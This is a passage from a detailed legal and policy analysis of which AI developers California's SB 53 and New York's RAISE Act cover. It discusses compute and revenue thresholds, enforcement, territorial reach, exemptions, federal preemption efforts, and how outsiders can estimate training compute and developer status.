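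The compute threshold largely resolves the second worry, because a company that is only exploring AI is unlikely to train a model with 10^26 operations. The first worry is more serious, but the trade groups' example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, doesn't support their point about revenue. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which the standard formula converts to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Removing the revenue test would not have brought V3 under SB 53. The trade groups also described the amended bill as covering models only from companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooks the lighter tier for smaller developers.

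New York first measured a developer's size by its spending on compute rather than its revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for training such models. The bill calculated this cost from the average published price of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, regardless of what the developer paid.

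This compute-cost test would have weakened as computing became cheaper. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100 hours. That run costs $139 million at $2 an hour, but at $1.40 an hour it costs $97 million and falls below the $100 million threshold.

New York adopted the revenue test as part of a political compromise. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says that Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to adopt California's definitions to align the two states. The account includes no argument that revenue is a better measure than spending.

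Commentary from this period can mislead. A National Law Review article written just after Hochul signed the original bill combines the coming $500 million revenue test with the old $100 million compute cost test, but the final law has no cost test.

MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers. That is true of the leading labs, but the change matters a great deal to other companies:

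| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million spent on compute, $30 million in revenue | All duties | Lighter duties |
| $90 million spent on compute, $50 billion in revenue | No duties | All duties |
| $300 million spent on compute, $50 billion in revenue | All duties | All duties |

The first row describes a lab that has investor funding for a very large model but does not yet have many customers. New York originally treated such a lab as a large developer and now treats it as a smaller one.

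### What a state can do to a smaller developer

Neither act provides a civil penalty for a smaller developer that ignores its lighter duties. New York's penalty clause, in the State Senate's text, applies "where a large frontier developer fails" to meet its obligations, and California's begins with "a large frontier developer".

Legal summaries don't always make clear that SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) refers to penalties for violating "a frontier developer's obligations", which sounds as though it includes all frontier developers. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) correctly connects the penalties to large developers.

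DIGIT's fines of $1,000 a day don't reach smaller developers. They punish failures to file a disclosure statement or pay an assessment, and only large developers owe those. The clause could look broader because it starts with "any person" and mentions a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines.

However, a company's status depends on its actual revenue, so a large developer that calls itself small because it mistakenly left out an affiliate's sales is still liable for penalties.

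The strongest direct remedy against a smaller developer is its safety staff's right under SB 53 to sue over retaliation. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger or a violation contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. A smaller developer therefore faces no penalty under the act for failing to publish a transparency report, but firing the safety researcher who reported the failure could be expensive. If a lab makes nobody responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, SB 53's whistleblower rules protect none of its staff, although California's general whistleblower law still would.

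The states could also try other laws. California's unfair-competition law prohibits business practices that violate another statute, and lets the Attorney General seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 provides that its duties don't limit remedies under existing law, which helps the state's case. A smaller developer would reply that the legislature deliberately penalised only large developers, and that the Attorney General can't use another statute to override that choice. A court order to publish the missing report seems easier to justify than a fine, because it would enforce the duty without adding a penalty the legislature left out.

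New York's Attorney General has a weaker basis for seeking court orders against smaller developers. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the Attorney General seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law. Another article of the General Business Law expressly places repeated violations under that section. The RAISE Act has no such provision, although it preserves remedies under other laws. The original bill also let the Attorney General seek a court order directly, but the amended penalty clause dropped this power, so a smaller developer could argue that the legislature meant to remove it.

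Developers of any size can still be sued for deceptive advertising, for negligence or on other ordinary legal grounds. Most of these claims require that someone was misled or harmed, so they are poor substitutes for a duty to disclose risks beforehand.

### Whether low revenue justifies lighter duties

The commentary *More on SB 53* called the revenue threshold a "small developer carveout". The name is a little misleading, because a company with low revenue can still be very well funded.

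A lab could raise $5 billion, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and use it only for its own research. With almost no revenue, it wouldn't need a frontier AI framework. It wouldn't have to explain how it protects the model's weights from theft, or send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. It also wouldn't have to publish a transparency report, because it never deploys the model. Its main remaining duty would be to report critical safety incidents, and neither act penalises it for failing to do so. Under New York's original bill, this lab would have been a large developer if its compute cost exceeded $100 million, and most internal use of the model would have counted as deployment.

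Anthropic's argument that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models doesn't answer this objection. It is a good reason to exempt companies below 10^26 operations, but the compute threshold already does that. The revenue test affects only companies above that threshold, whose models the legislature chose to treat as potentially dangerous.

The argument about burden is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' other claims. They told the Senate that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that the bill requires little beyond what large companies already do voluntarily. If both claims are right, a lab that can pay for that training can probably also pay a few people to write and follow a safety framework.

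Other reasons for using revenue are stronger. The heavier duties continue even in years when a company isn't raising money, and New York charges large developers a share of DIGIT's costs. Companies also already record their revenue for other purposes, whereas New York's old test relied on the developer's own estimate of compute costs at market prices. Finally, low revenue often means few customers, which limits how many people could misuse a model. This last reason is weaker for the risks at issue here, because a model that is stolen or escapes control can cause harm without any customers.

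Cheaper computing may strengthen the case for relief. If the price of computing fell to a tenth of the $2 an hour assumed above, 10^26 operations would cost about $14 million, and many more companies with limited resources could afford them. For now, the objection seems stronger than the replies, at least for labs with billions of dollars from investors. A test that imposed the heavier duties on companies with either high revenue or high compute spending would cover those labs while sparing poorer ones. Such a test would fit a goal already in California's law. Under that law, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend how to keep the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" companies, which would include a lab with $5 billion in the bank and no revenue.

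## Territory, exempt bodies and the powers to change the laws' reach

New York's law applies only to models with some connection to the state, and it exempts certain universities and public bodies. California's law doesn't address most of these points, leaving courts to decide them.

### Where the model has to be

Section 1425 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Legislature's amending bill, limits the act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster addresses its advice to companies that do business in New York and develop foundation models, but a company with a hundred salespeople in Manhattan would have no obligations under the act if its frontier model were not developed, deployed or operated in the state. The act does cover a company that sells nothing in New York if a few of its engineers help to train the model from an office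 there.

The final RAISE Act covers models developed in New York as well as those available to its residents. A lab that trains a model partly in New York and keeps it for its own staff has still developed it there, and one of the heavier duties, regularly summarising the risks from internal use, is meant for such models. Law firms tend to describe the territorial clause too narrowly, as a market test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarised the original act as reaching models available to New York residents, and the firm's later alert describes the amended act in much the same way.

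A foreign developer that does all its training abroad has no obligations under New York's RAISE Act during training, even if it plans to sell in the state later. It must have a transparency report by the day of release, and if it is large, also a framework and a disclosure statement.

MultiState points out that SB 53 has no equivalent clause. Read literally, the law would require a lab in Seoul with customers only in South Korea to publish a transparency report. A court is unlikely to read it that way, because California's Supreme Court presumes that the legislature doesn't mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless it clearly says so. The court relied on that presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), when it refused to apply the state's unfair-competition law to overtime claims for work non-residents had done outside California.

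The presumption doesn't settle what has to happen in California for SB 53 to apply. Training a model there is surely enough. Offering one to Californians should be enough too, since deployment triggers the duty to publish and part of the deployment takes place in the state. The California Legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally. So in most cases SB 53's silence leads to roughly the same result as New York's clause, though the result is less certain in borderline cases. A San Francisco company that trains a model in Oregon and sells it only in Japan is probably still covered by SB 53, because it runs the project from California.

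The federal Constitution also limits the laws' reach, because courts read its Commerce Clause as restricting state laws that interfere with trade beyond the state's borders, even where Congress has passed no law (the "dormant Commerce Clause"). MultiState thinks New York's territorial clause could help the RAISE Act survive such a challenge. SB 53 has no such clause, but the risk to it seems modest. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork sold in the state, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the federal appeals court for California struck down a California rule on art sales, but only for sales outside the state. A court that followed both cases would let California regulate models offered to Californians but would refuse to apply SB 53 to the lab in Seoul. If a court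 rejects one application of SB 53, the law's severability clause protects the others.

### Three kinds of foreign developer

Suppose three developers outside the United States each train a model above 10^26 operations, entirely abroad.

One runs a website and a programming interface that Americans can use. This makes the model available in both states, so the company has deployed it there. It also has paying customers in New York and California, so courts in both states would probably accept jurisdiction, the power to decide a case against it. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the same federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian e-commerce company over data it had allegedly taken from his phone.

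Another developer has no American service of its own and licenses its model to a US cloud company, which runs it and sells access. Even if the cloud company hosts the model in Virginia, customers in New York can use it, so it is deployed at least partly in New York. Section 1425 doesn't require the developer itself to deploy it there. The duties still fall on the developer, since hosting a model doesn't make the cloud company a frontier developer.

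This developer has a better argument against registering with DIGIT. The registration duty applies to a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and this one dealt only with a cloud company that may be based in Seattle. It could also dispute jurisdiction. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts couldn't hear a claim against an English manufacturer whose American distributor had sold one machine there, because the manufacturer had not targeted the state. That argument would probably be weaker here, because the cloud service has thousands of users in New York and a developer that takes a share of every sale should expect sales there.

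The last developer only posts its weights for anyone to download, which counts as deployment under both laws. When a New York company runs the model on its own computers, the model is also operating in the state, even if the developer doesn't know about it. Hugging Face, where many developers post their weights, is based in New York City. The wording of the RAISE Act therefore covers this developer fairly clearly.

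Enforcing the act against this developer would be much harder. It may have no contracts, revenue or property in the United States. A court may decide that uploading a file for the whole world does not amount to targeting New York or California, and foreign courts rarely enforce another country's penalties. But unlike the other two developers, which can switch off access, this one can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it can't end its model's connection with New York.

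### Exempt bodies and specialised models

Most of the exemptions appear in only one of the two laws:

| Exclusion | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| University research | Accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models | None |
| Public computing bodies | The Empire AI consortium and a related institute | None |
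| Government bodies | Outside the definition of "person", which is limited to nongovernmental organisations | "Person" not defined |
| Models too specialised to be foundation models | Not covered | Not covered |
| Conflict with a federal contract | None | The act gives way where it strictly conflicts with the contract's terms |

New York exempts universities only if they are in the state, and only for academic research. A Massachusetts university whose model is used in New York would not qualify, and a New York university that sold access to its model would have to meet the law's ordinary duties for that business.

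A university might also transfer its finished model to a company. The original act's exemption, as Davis Wright Tremaine described it, covered only research that the institution did not later assign to someone else. The amended exemption drops that condition. If a New York university trains a frontier model for research and then sells all rights in it to a start-up, on a plain reading neither is a frontier developer with duties under the act. The university is exempt for the research, and the start-up did not train the model. The university would still have to argue that the sale was part of its research. The act does address transfers, requiring a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of its model changes, but it has no rule that makes the buyer a developer.

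Empire AI is a state-backed consortium of New York research institutions that share a computing centre. Its exemption, unlike the universities', isn't limited to research. The exemption covers only the consortium itself, so a private company would not become exempt by training a model on the consortium's machines. SB 53 provides for planning a similar public computing cluster once the state funds the work, but does not exempt the cluster, called CalCompute.

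In California, a private university that trained a frontier model would be a frontier developer, and probably a large one, because many research universities take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. A public university could argue that it is not a "person". In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, partly because the legislature had not clearly included them. These questions are mostly theoretical for now, because few universities can spend more than $100 million on a single training run.

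SB 53's federal-contract clause excuses a developer from particular duties, but the law still covers the developer. If a contract with an intelligence agency forbids a company to reveal that a model exists, the company need not publish a transparency report on that model, but it must still meet all its duties for its other models. Both laws also exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of "catastrophic risk".

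The exclusion of specialised models follows from the three-part definition of a foundation model (broad data, general output, adaptability). A model that fails any part is outside both laws, however large it is. For example, a system trained only on driving footage to steer cars is excluded because it isn't designed for general output. The exclusion doesn't apply to a coding assistant built on a general language model, because the underlying model meets all three parts and restricting the product to coding doesn't change how the developer trained that model.

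Scientific models are harder to classify. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model, Evo 2, on genomes from all domains of life. Researchers can adapt it to many biological tasks, but its output is DNA sequence, and whether that counts as "generality of output" is debatable. For now, Evo 2 is not covered either way because it used too little training compute. The standard formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations for a model with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, which is a forty-fifth of the threshold. The question will matter if someone trains a much larger model of this kind, and it is awkward for laws that list biological weapons among their main concerns.

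The original RAISE Act also covered some models because they were distilled from a frontier model. MultiState reports that the final version no longer does this. A distilled foundation model still meets the definition if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

### Who can move the thresholds

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It reports to the legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change them. A bill passed during 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, or immediately if two-thirds of each house approved it as urgent.

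The instructions to the department could lead to a higher compute threshold. It must consider how to keep "frontier developer" focused on companies that are "themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the leading labs train larger models, a threshold that tracks them has to rise, and the companies behind them are the first to fall below it. If California raised the threshold to 10^27, a company whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, even though its model would be just as capable as before. The department would hesitate to release such companies if it took seriously the legislature's own warning about future models from developers behind the frontier.

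The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that let a developer know its status before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can seldom verify whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold, because companies usually keep their training totals private. The department must also align its recommendations with definitions in federal law or regulations as far as the act's purposes allow, so Congress could influence California's thresholds even without overriding them.

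SB 53 voids any California city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

In New York, DIGIT can make rules "as needed" to implement the act. It can't change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, because the legislature put both in the statute. New York courts also stop agencies from making policy choices that belong to elected lawmakers. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for that reason.

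Within those limits, DIGIT could still change whether the law covers many companies near the thresholds. It could decide whose compute counts when one company fine-tunes another's model, how much influence an investor needs before it "controls" a start-up, or when a downloaded model is "operating" in New York. It could also publish examples of models too specialised to count, as the European Commission did in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. A court could reject an interpretation that strayed too far from the text, but most companies would follow the rule rather than challenge it.

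DIGIT may also add reporting and publication requirements, and this power is not limited to large developers. It could therefore impose them on smaller frontier developers, though the act's penalty for failing to publish or report would still apply only to large ones. From January 2028, DIGIT's annual report must include any changes it recommends to the act.

StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill at the end of October 2026 that would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. The bill is meant to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. It would cover the lab with $5 billion from investors and no sales, which now has only the lighter duties.

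A $1 billion spending test alone would miss a company with $50 billion in revenue that spent $300 million on a single frontier model, so the revenue test would have to remain to keep that company covered. The bill would also require examinations by state-licensed experts and let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. These powers would make coverage far more consequential than it is under a disclosure law.

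The bill will need to be reintroduced in January 2027, when a new legislative session begins. Wilson (2026) reported on 24 November, in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, that Governor Hochul has said AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address. According to Spangler, she had earlier raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch". This requirement would add a duty without changing who is covered.

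Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its definitions may not match those in the California and New York laws, so a developer should check them separately.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed federal agencies to contest any state AI law that stands in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and set up a Justice Department task force to bring the lawsuits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets. In a later policy framework, the White House asked for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

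Neither document changes who is covered. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so both laws stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. No federal suit against SB 53 appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If the federal government sued, it could use the Commerce Clause argument, which is strongest against applying SB 53 to developers with little connection to California. A complete win would remove every developer's duties under the challenged law, while a partial win might release only some foreign and out-of-state developers.

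xAI's challenge to a different California law could also affect SB 53. That law requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block it and that the state has asked the federal appeals court to uphold that refusal. xAI argues partly that the disclosures violate its freedom of speech. If it wins on that ground, developers could try the same argument against SB 53's requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports. If they succeeded, they would still be frontier developers under SB 53 but would have fewer duties. The appeals court's ruling would not bind courts in New York.

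Congress could change the laws' reach much more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on 4 June 2026 that would override state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both seem to fall under that ban. A state could argue that its transparency reports concern deployment rather than development, but only companies that train frontier models have to publish them.

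Under the federal bill, large developers would exchange state duties for federal ones. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that would face audits twice a year. Smaller frontier developers would probably lose their state duties and gain no comparable federal ones, because the bill's catastrophic-risk requirements apply to large developers. Both state laws would not be repealed and could take effect again after three years. General laws that don't target AI development, such as the unfair-competition statute California used against OpenAI, would probably still apply.

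Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call quoted a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the duty of care had no compute threshold, it could apply to many companies that neither state law covers now.

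These were two of many proposals. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. StateScoop reported that in November Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI was still citing the lack of federal AI policy as a reason for states to act. The Senate has also rejected overriding state AI law before, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

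## What outsiders can find out about a developer's status

A developer can work out whether it has passed 10^26 operations, but neither law expressly requires it to publish the figure. Training compute is not among the basic facts required in a transparency report or the ten subjects a framework must cover. Other governments have left the same gap. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked federal order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

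Outsiders therefore have to combine independent estimates, the company's own statements and, from 2027, New York's list of registered developers.

### Estimates of training compute

Most public compute estimates come from Epoch AI. Its *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 models, last updated on 24 November 2026. According to its *Estimation*, Epoch AI's researchers use the developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise, they apply standard formulas to the model's size and training data, or to the chips used and the training time.

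Many developers publish none of these details, in which case the researchers may estimate a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, they fit a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute they know, and read off the compute that matches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the tests.

Epoch AI checked this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true compute, and the one for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low. With errors of that size, a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, could easily have used 7 × 10^25, which is under it.

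The method is also getting less useful. Newer models achieve more with the same training compute, so a curve fitted to older models tends to overstate how much newer ones used. Most leading models are now reasoning models, like OpenAI's o1, whose scores partly reflect the extra compute they use when answering. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models.

Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label, which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of about 31. Applied to the threshold of 10^26, the labels give these limits:

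| Label | Whole range is above the threshold if the estimate exceeds | Whole range is below the threshold if the estimate is under |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Speculative | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. So no known model was large enough for an estimate labeled "Likely" or "Speculative" to place it clearly above the threshold. Estimates with those labels are more useful for showing that a small model falls below it.

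Epoch AI's confidence labels are imprecise. Each one describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests. A figure that comes directly from the developer also gets the "Confident" label, even though Epoch AI sees "little room for error" in it. If a company publishes its parameter and training token counts, an outsider is better off multiplying them to estimate compute than relying on the label's factor of 3.

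An estimate near the threshold of 10^26 operations can leave it unclear whether a model is a frontier model. Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which would make it a frontier model, but Epoch's probable range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, or half to twice the threshold.

Epoch AI reached its estimate indirectly, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller Anthropic model that it thought had taken between 1 and 4 × 10^25 operations to train. It judged that Opus 4 was almost certainly a larger run, perhaps comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. But the same list puts those two models on opposite sides of the threshold, with GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The Opus 4 entry is labeled "Speculative", and a factor of 31 would stretch the range from about 5 × 10^24 to nearly 5 × 10^27. The narrower range is probably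 the better guide because it reflects what Epoch AI knew about this model in particular, but it is still an informed guess.

Anthropic is covered either way. But if a company had only one model of that size, outsiders couldn't tell from the same entry whether it was covered.

Epoch AI's main compute figure for a model may be lower than the statutory total, because Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, whereas both laws add later training to the original run. The gap grows as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

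### What data centres can reveal

Outsiders can more easily use evidence about a company's chips to rule out coverage than to prove it. A company with 2,000 H100s, running at 40% utilisation, would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations. If it has no access to other chips, it almost certainly hasn't trained a frontier model. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish in a month, but it might instead use them to serve customers or to train many smaller models. Rented chips make both conclusions less certain, because a company that owns no data centre can still complete a very large run.

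Cloud companies have much better evidence. Their billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to deploy now. In one set of tests, software also recognised AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The records are private, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires cloud companies to report on their customers.

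People outside the industry mostly have to rely on signs such as electricity use and infrared images of buildings. These can reveal a large data centre, but power use alone doesn't show whether it is training AI or running, say, climate simulations. Chips that securely count their own operations would be far more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

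### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (30 May 2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A model is "notable" if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important.

To make the projection, Epoch AI extended the trend in the size of the largest training run, which had been growing 4.6-fold a year. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010, and counted how many would pass the threshold. Different assumptions about investment and competition gave 10 to 80 models by 2027 and 61 to 528 by 2030.

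*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) separately projected 81 released models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. Steady growth between Epoch AI's two central figures would give about 120 by then, which is higher than 81 but within that range.

There doesn't seem to be an up-to-date public count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list of the largest models stops at mid-2025. It identifies 33 models above 10^25 operations, but only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have a central estimate above 10^26. Grok 4 brings the total to at least three. The true number is probably much higher, because several leading models on the list have no numerical estimate and developers have released many larger models since.

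Even a complete count of models would not show how many companies are covered, because one developer may have trained ten of them. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later post-trained versions as one, and leaves out models that nobody has announced. It searched mainly among companies known to have enough chips, models that are downloaded often, and models that score well on public tests. That search would miss a lab that keeps a very large model for its own research, although both laws could cover such a lab. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Data on AI Models* that public information limits its coverage.

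### What companies say about themselves

The best evidence is a company's explicit statement that it is a frontier developer under one of the laws. The company knows how much compute it uses, and it has little reason to accept duties and risk penalties under a law that doesn't cover it. A denial deserves less weight, because the company benefits if people believe it.

A published safety framework does not prove that a company is a large frontier developer. Davis Polk notes that New York requires frameworks only from large frontier developers, but companies also publish them voluntarily. In May 2024, before either law existed, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, and that commitment had no compute threshold. A company may also publish a framework to reassure customers, or to have one ready before it starts a training run that would make it a frontier developer.

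A developer that writes "We publish this framework to meet our obligations as a large frontier developer" is in effect admitting that it is one. Writing "This framework is consistent with SB 53" is not an admission, since a company with no frontier model could write the same sentence. A promise to comply with "applicable law" leaves open whether the law applies.

A developer's transparency reports don't reliably show its status either. Large developers must include risk summaries, but a company that tests its models voluntarily might include them too. A report without them might come from a smaller frontier developer or from a company that neither law covers.

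It is even harder to judge the status of a developer that has published nothing. A developer still training its first large model has nothing to release, so it doesn't owe a transparency report yet. One with low revenue doesn't owe a framework, and neither act would penalise it for failing to publish the transparency report it does owe. Some companies will also have misread or ignored the definitions. If a company has well over $500 million in revenue and has already released its best model, publishing nothing is somewhat stronger evidence, though not proof, that it isn't covered, since breaking the law could cost it $1 million per violation.

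A model card that gives training compute is much more useful. When Inflection AI announced Inflection-2, for example, it reported about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Such a figure may leave out the compute used for post-training or for an earlier model that the developer built on, so a pre-training figure of 9 × 10^25 would not show that the finished model stayed below the threshold.

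Remarks about cost are weaker evidence. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used them to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The upper end is exactly the threshold. The range is wide because Anthropic was vague about the cost and didn't say how much computing the money had bought.

Securities filings are most useful for the revenue test. A listed company publishes audited accounts, and investors can sue if it misstates them. Its financial year may not match the laws' calendar year, but the total from four quarterly reports is usually close enough, and the difference matters only when revenue is near $500 million. Filings rarely give the compute used for a particular model. A company may warn investors that SB 53 "could" impose costs, but that is not an admission of coverage, because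 companies routinely list laws that might affect them.

Private companies rarely publish their accounts. Press reports often give a run rate, which the laws don't use, and an outsider may not know whether a large investor controls the company. So it can be as hard to tell whether a start-up meets the revenue threshold as whether it meets the compute threshold.

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the compute that California and New York require, so a model's presence on the list would be a reason to check whether its developer is covered by the state laws, but wouldn't prove that it is.

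### New York's register

Of the two states, only New York will publish developers' names. Section 1428 in the New York State Senate's text requires a disclosure statement to give the developer's identity, offices and main owners, every name it does business under, and three contacts, the first of whom answers questions from government bodies. A privately held developer must also list anyone who held 5% or more during the previous five years, while a publicly traded one need only list owners of 50% or more. None of these items reveals a model's name, its training compute or the developer's revenue. DIGIT can require further information, so it could ask for a compute figure on its form.

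DIGIT must publish a list of filers without their contacts' details, but the act is unclear about whether the list should include anything beyond names. The legislature wouldn't have needed to exclude contact details if it had wanted only names, which suggests that DIGIT may publish addresses and owners too. Information on owners would help outsiders identify affiliates, but it would cover only companies already above the revenue threshold. Start-ups whose status could depend on who controls them don't have to file.

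A journalist might also request a disclosure statement under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports from that law, as Bot Mutiny points out, but section 1428 has no similar exemption for disclosure statements. DIGIT could still try to withhold trade secrets or sensitive commercial information.

A company's presence on the list will be strong evidence that it is a large frontier developer. The company will have told a regulator that it is one, and few companies are likely to register just to be safe, because filing makes them liable for a share of DIGIT's costs. Absence from the list will be much weaker evidence of a company's status, because the company might be a smaller developer, have no frontier model with a connection to New York, or have failed to register.

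DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not registering, but only after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue. The Attorney General might argue that the act's million-dollar penalties for missing documents also apply to a missing disclosure statement. A well-known company may care more about the embarrassment of operating unregistered than about the fine.

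The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a phrase the act does not define. It could mean any frontier model that belongs to a large developer, or an especially large frontier model, though the act gives no second size threshold. Because the clause covers "any person" who operates such a model, read literally it might even apply to a bank that runs another company's model.

The first meaning makes the most sense because the clause enforces a disclosure that only large developers must make, and a court would probably treat the phrase as a drafting error. Until a court or DIGIT settles the question, a company that refuses to register has an extra argument against a fine.

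No list of filers appears to have been published since the portal opened on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny reported two days later that the portal was behind a login and that the state's announcement named no registered companies. EconoTimes named none on 18 November either. DIGIT's duty to publish a list takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, and section 1428 sets no deadline for the first list.

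California has no equivalent of New York's list. SB 53 doesn't create a register or direct any state office to name covered developers, and no official list appears to exist. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents each year, but SB 53 exempts the incident reports themselves from the state's public records law. Outsiders may therefore use New York's list to judge coverage in California, which is reasonable because the two laws define a large frontier developer in the same way. They would still need to check that the company has enough connection with California.

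### Four possible verdicts

Taken together, the evidence about a company can support one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence about compute | Evidence about revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Covered as large | An admission, a place on New York's list, a published total above 10^26, or an outside estimate whose whole range is above it | More than $500 million for the company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year; an explicit admission or a place on New York's list is enough |
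| Covered as smaller | An admission, a published total above 10^26, or an outside estimate whose whole range is above it | $500 million or less, including the revenue of anyone who controls the company |
| Probably not covered | Published details or estimates that put its largest known model clearly below 10^26, or good evidence that it only uses other companies' models, with no sign of a larger run | None needed |
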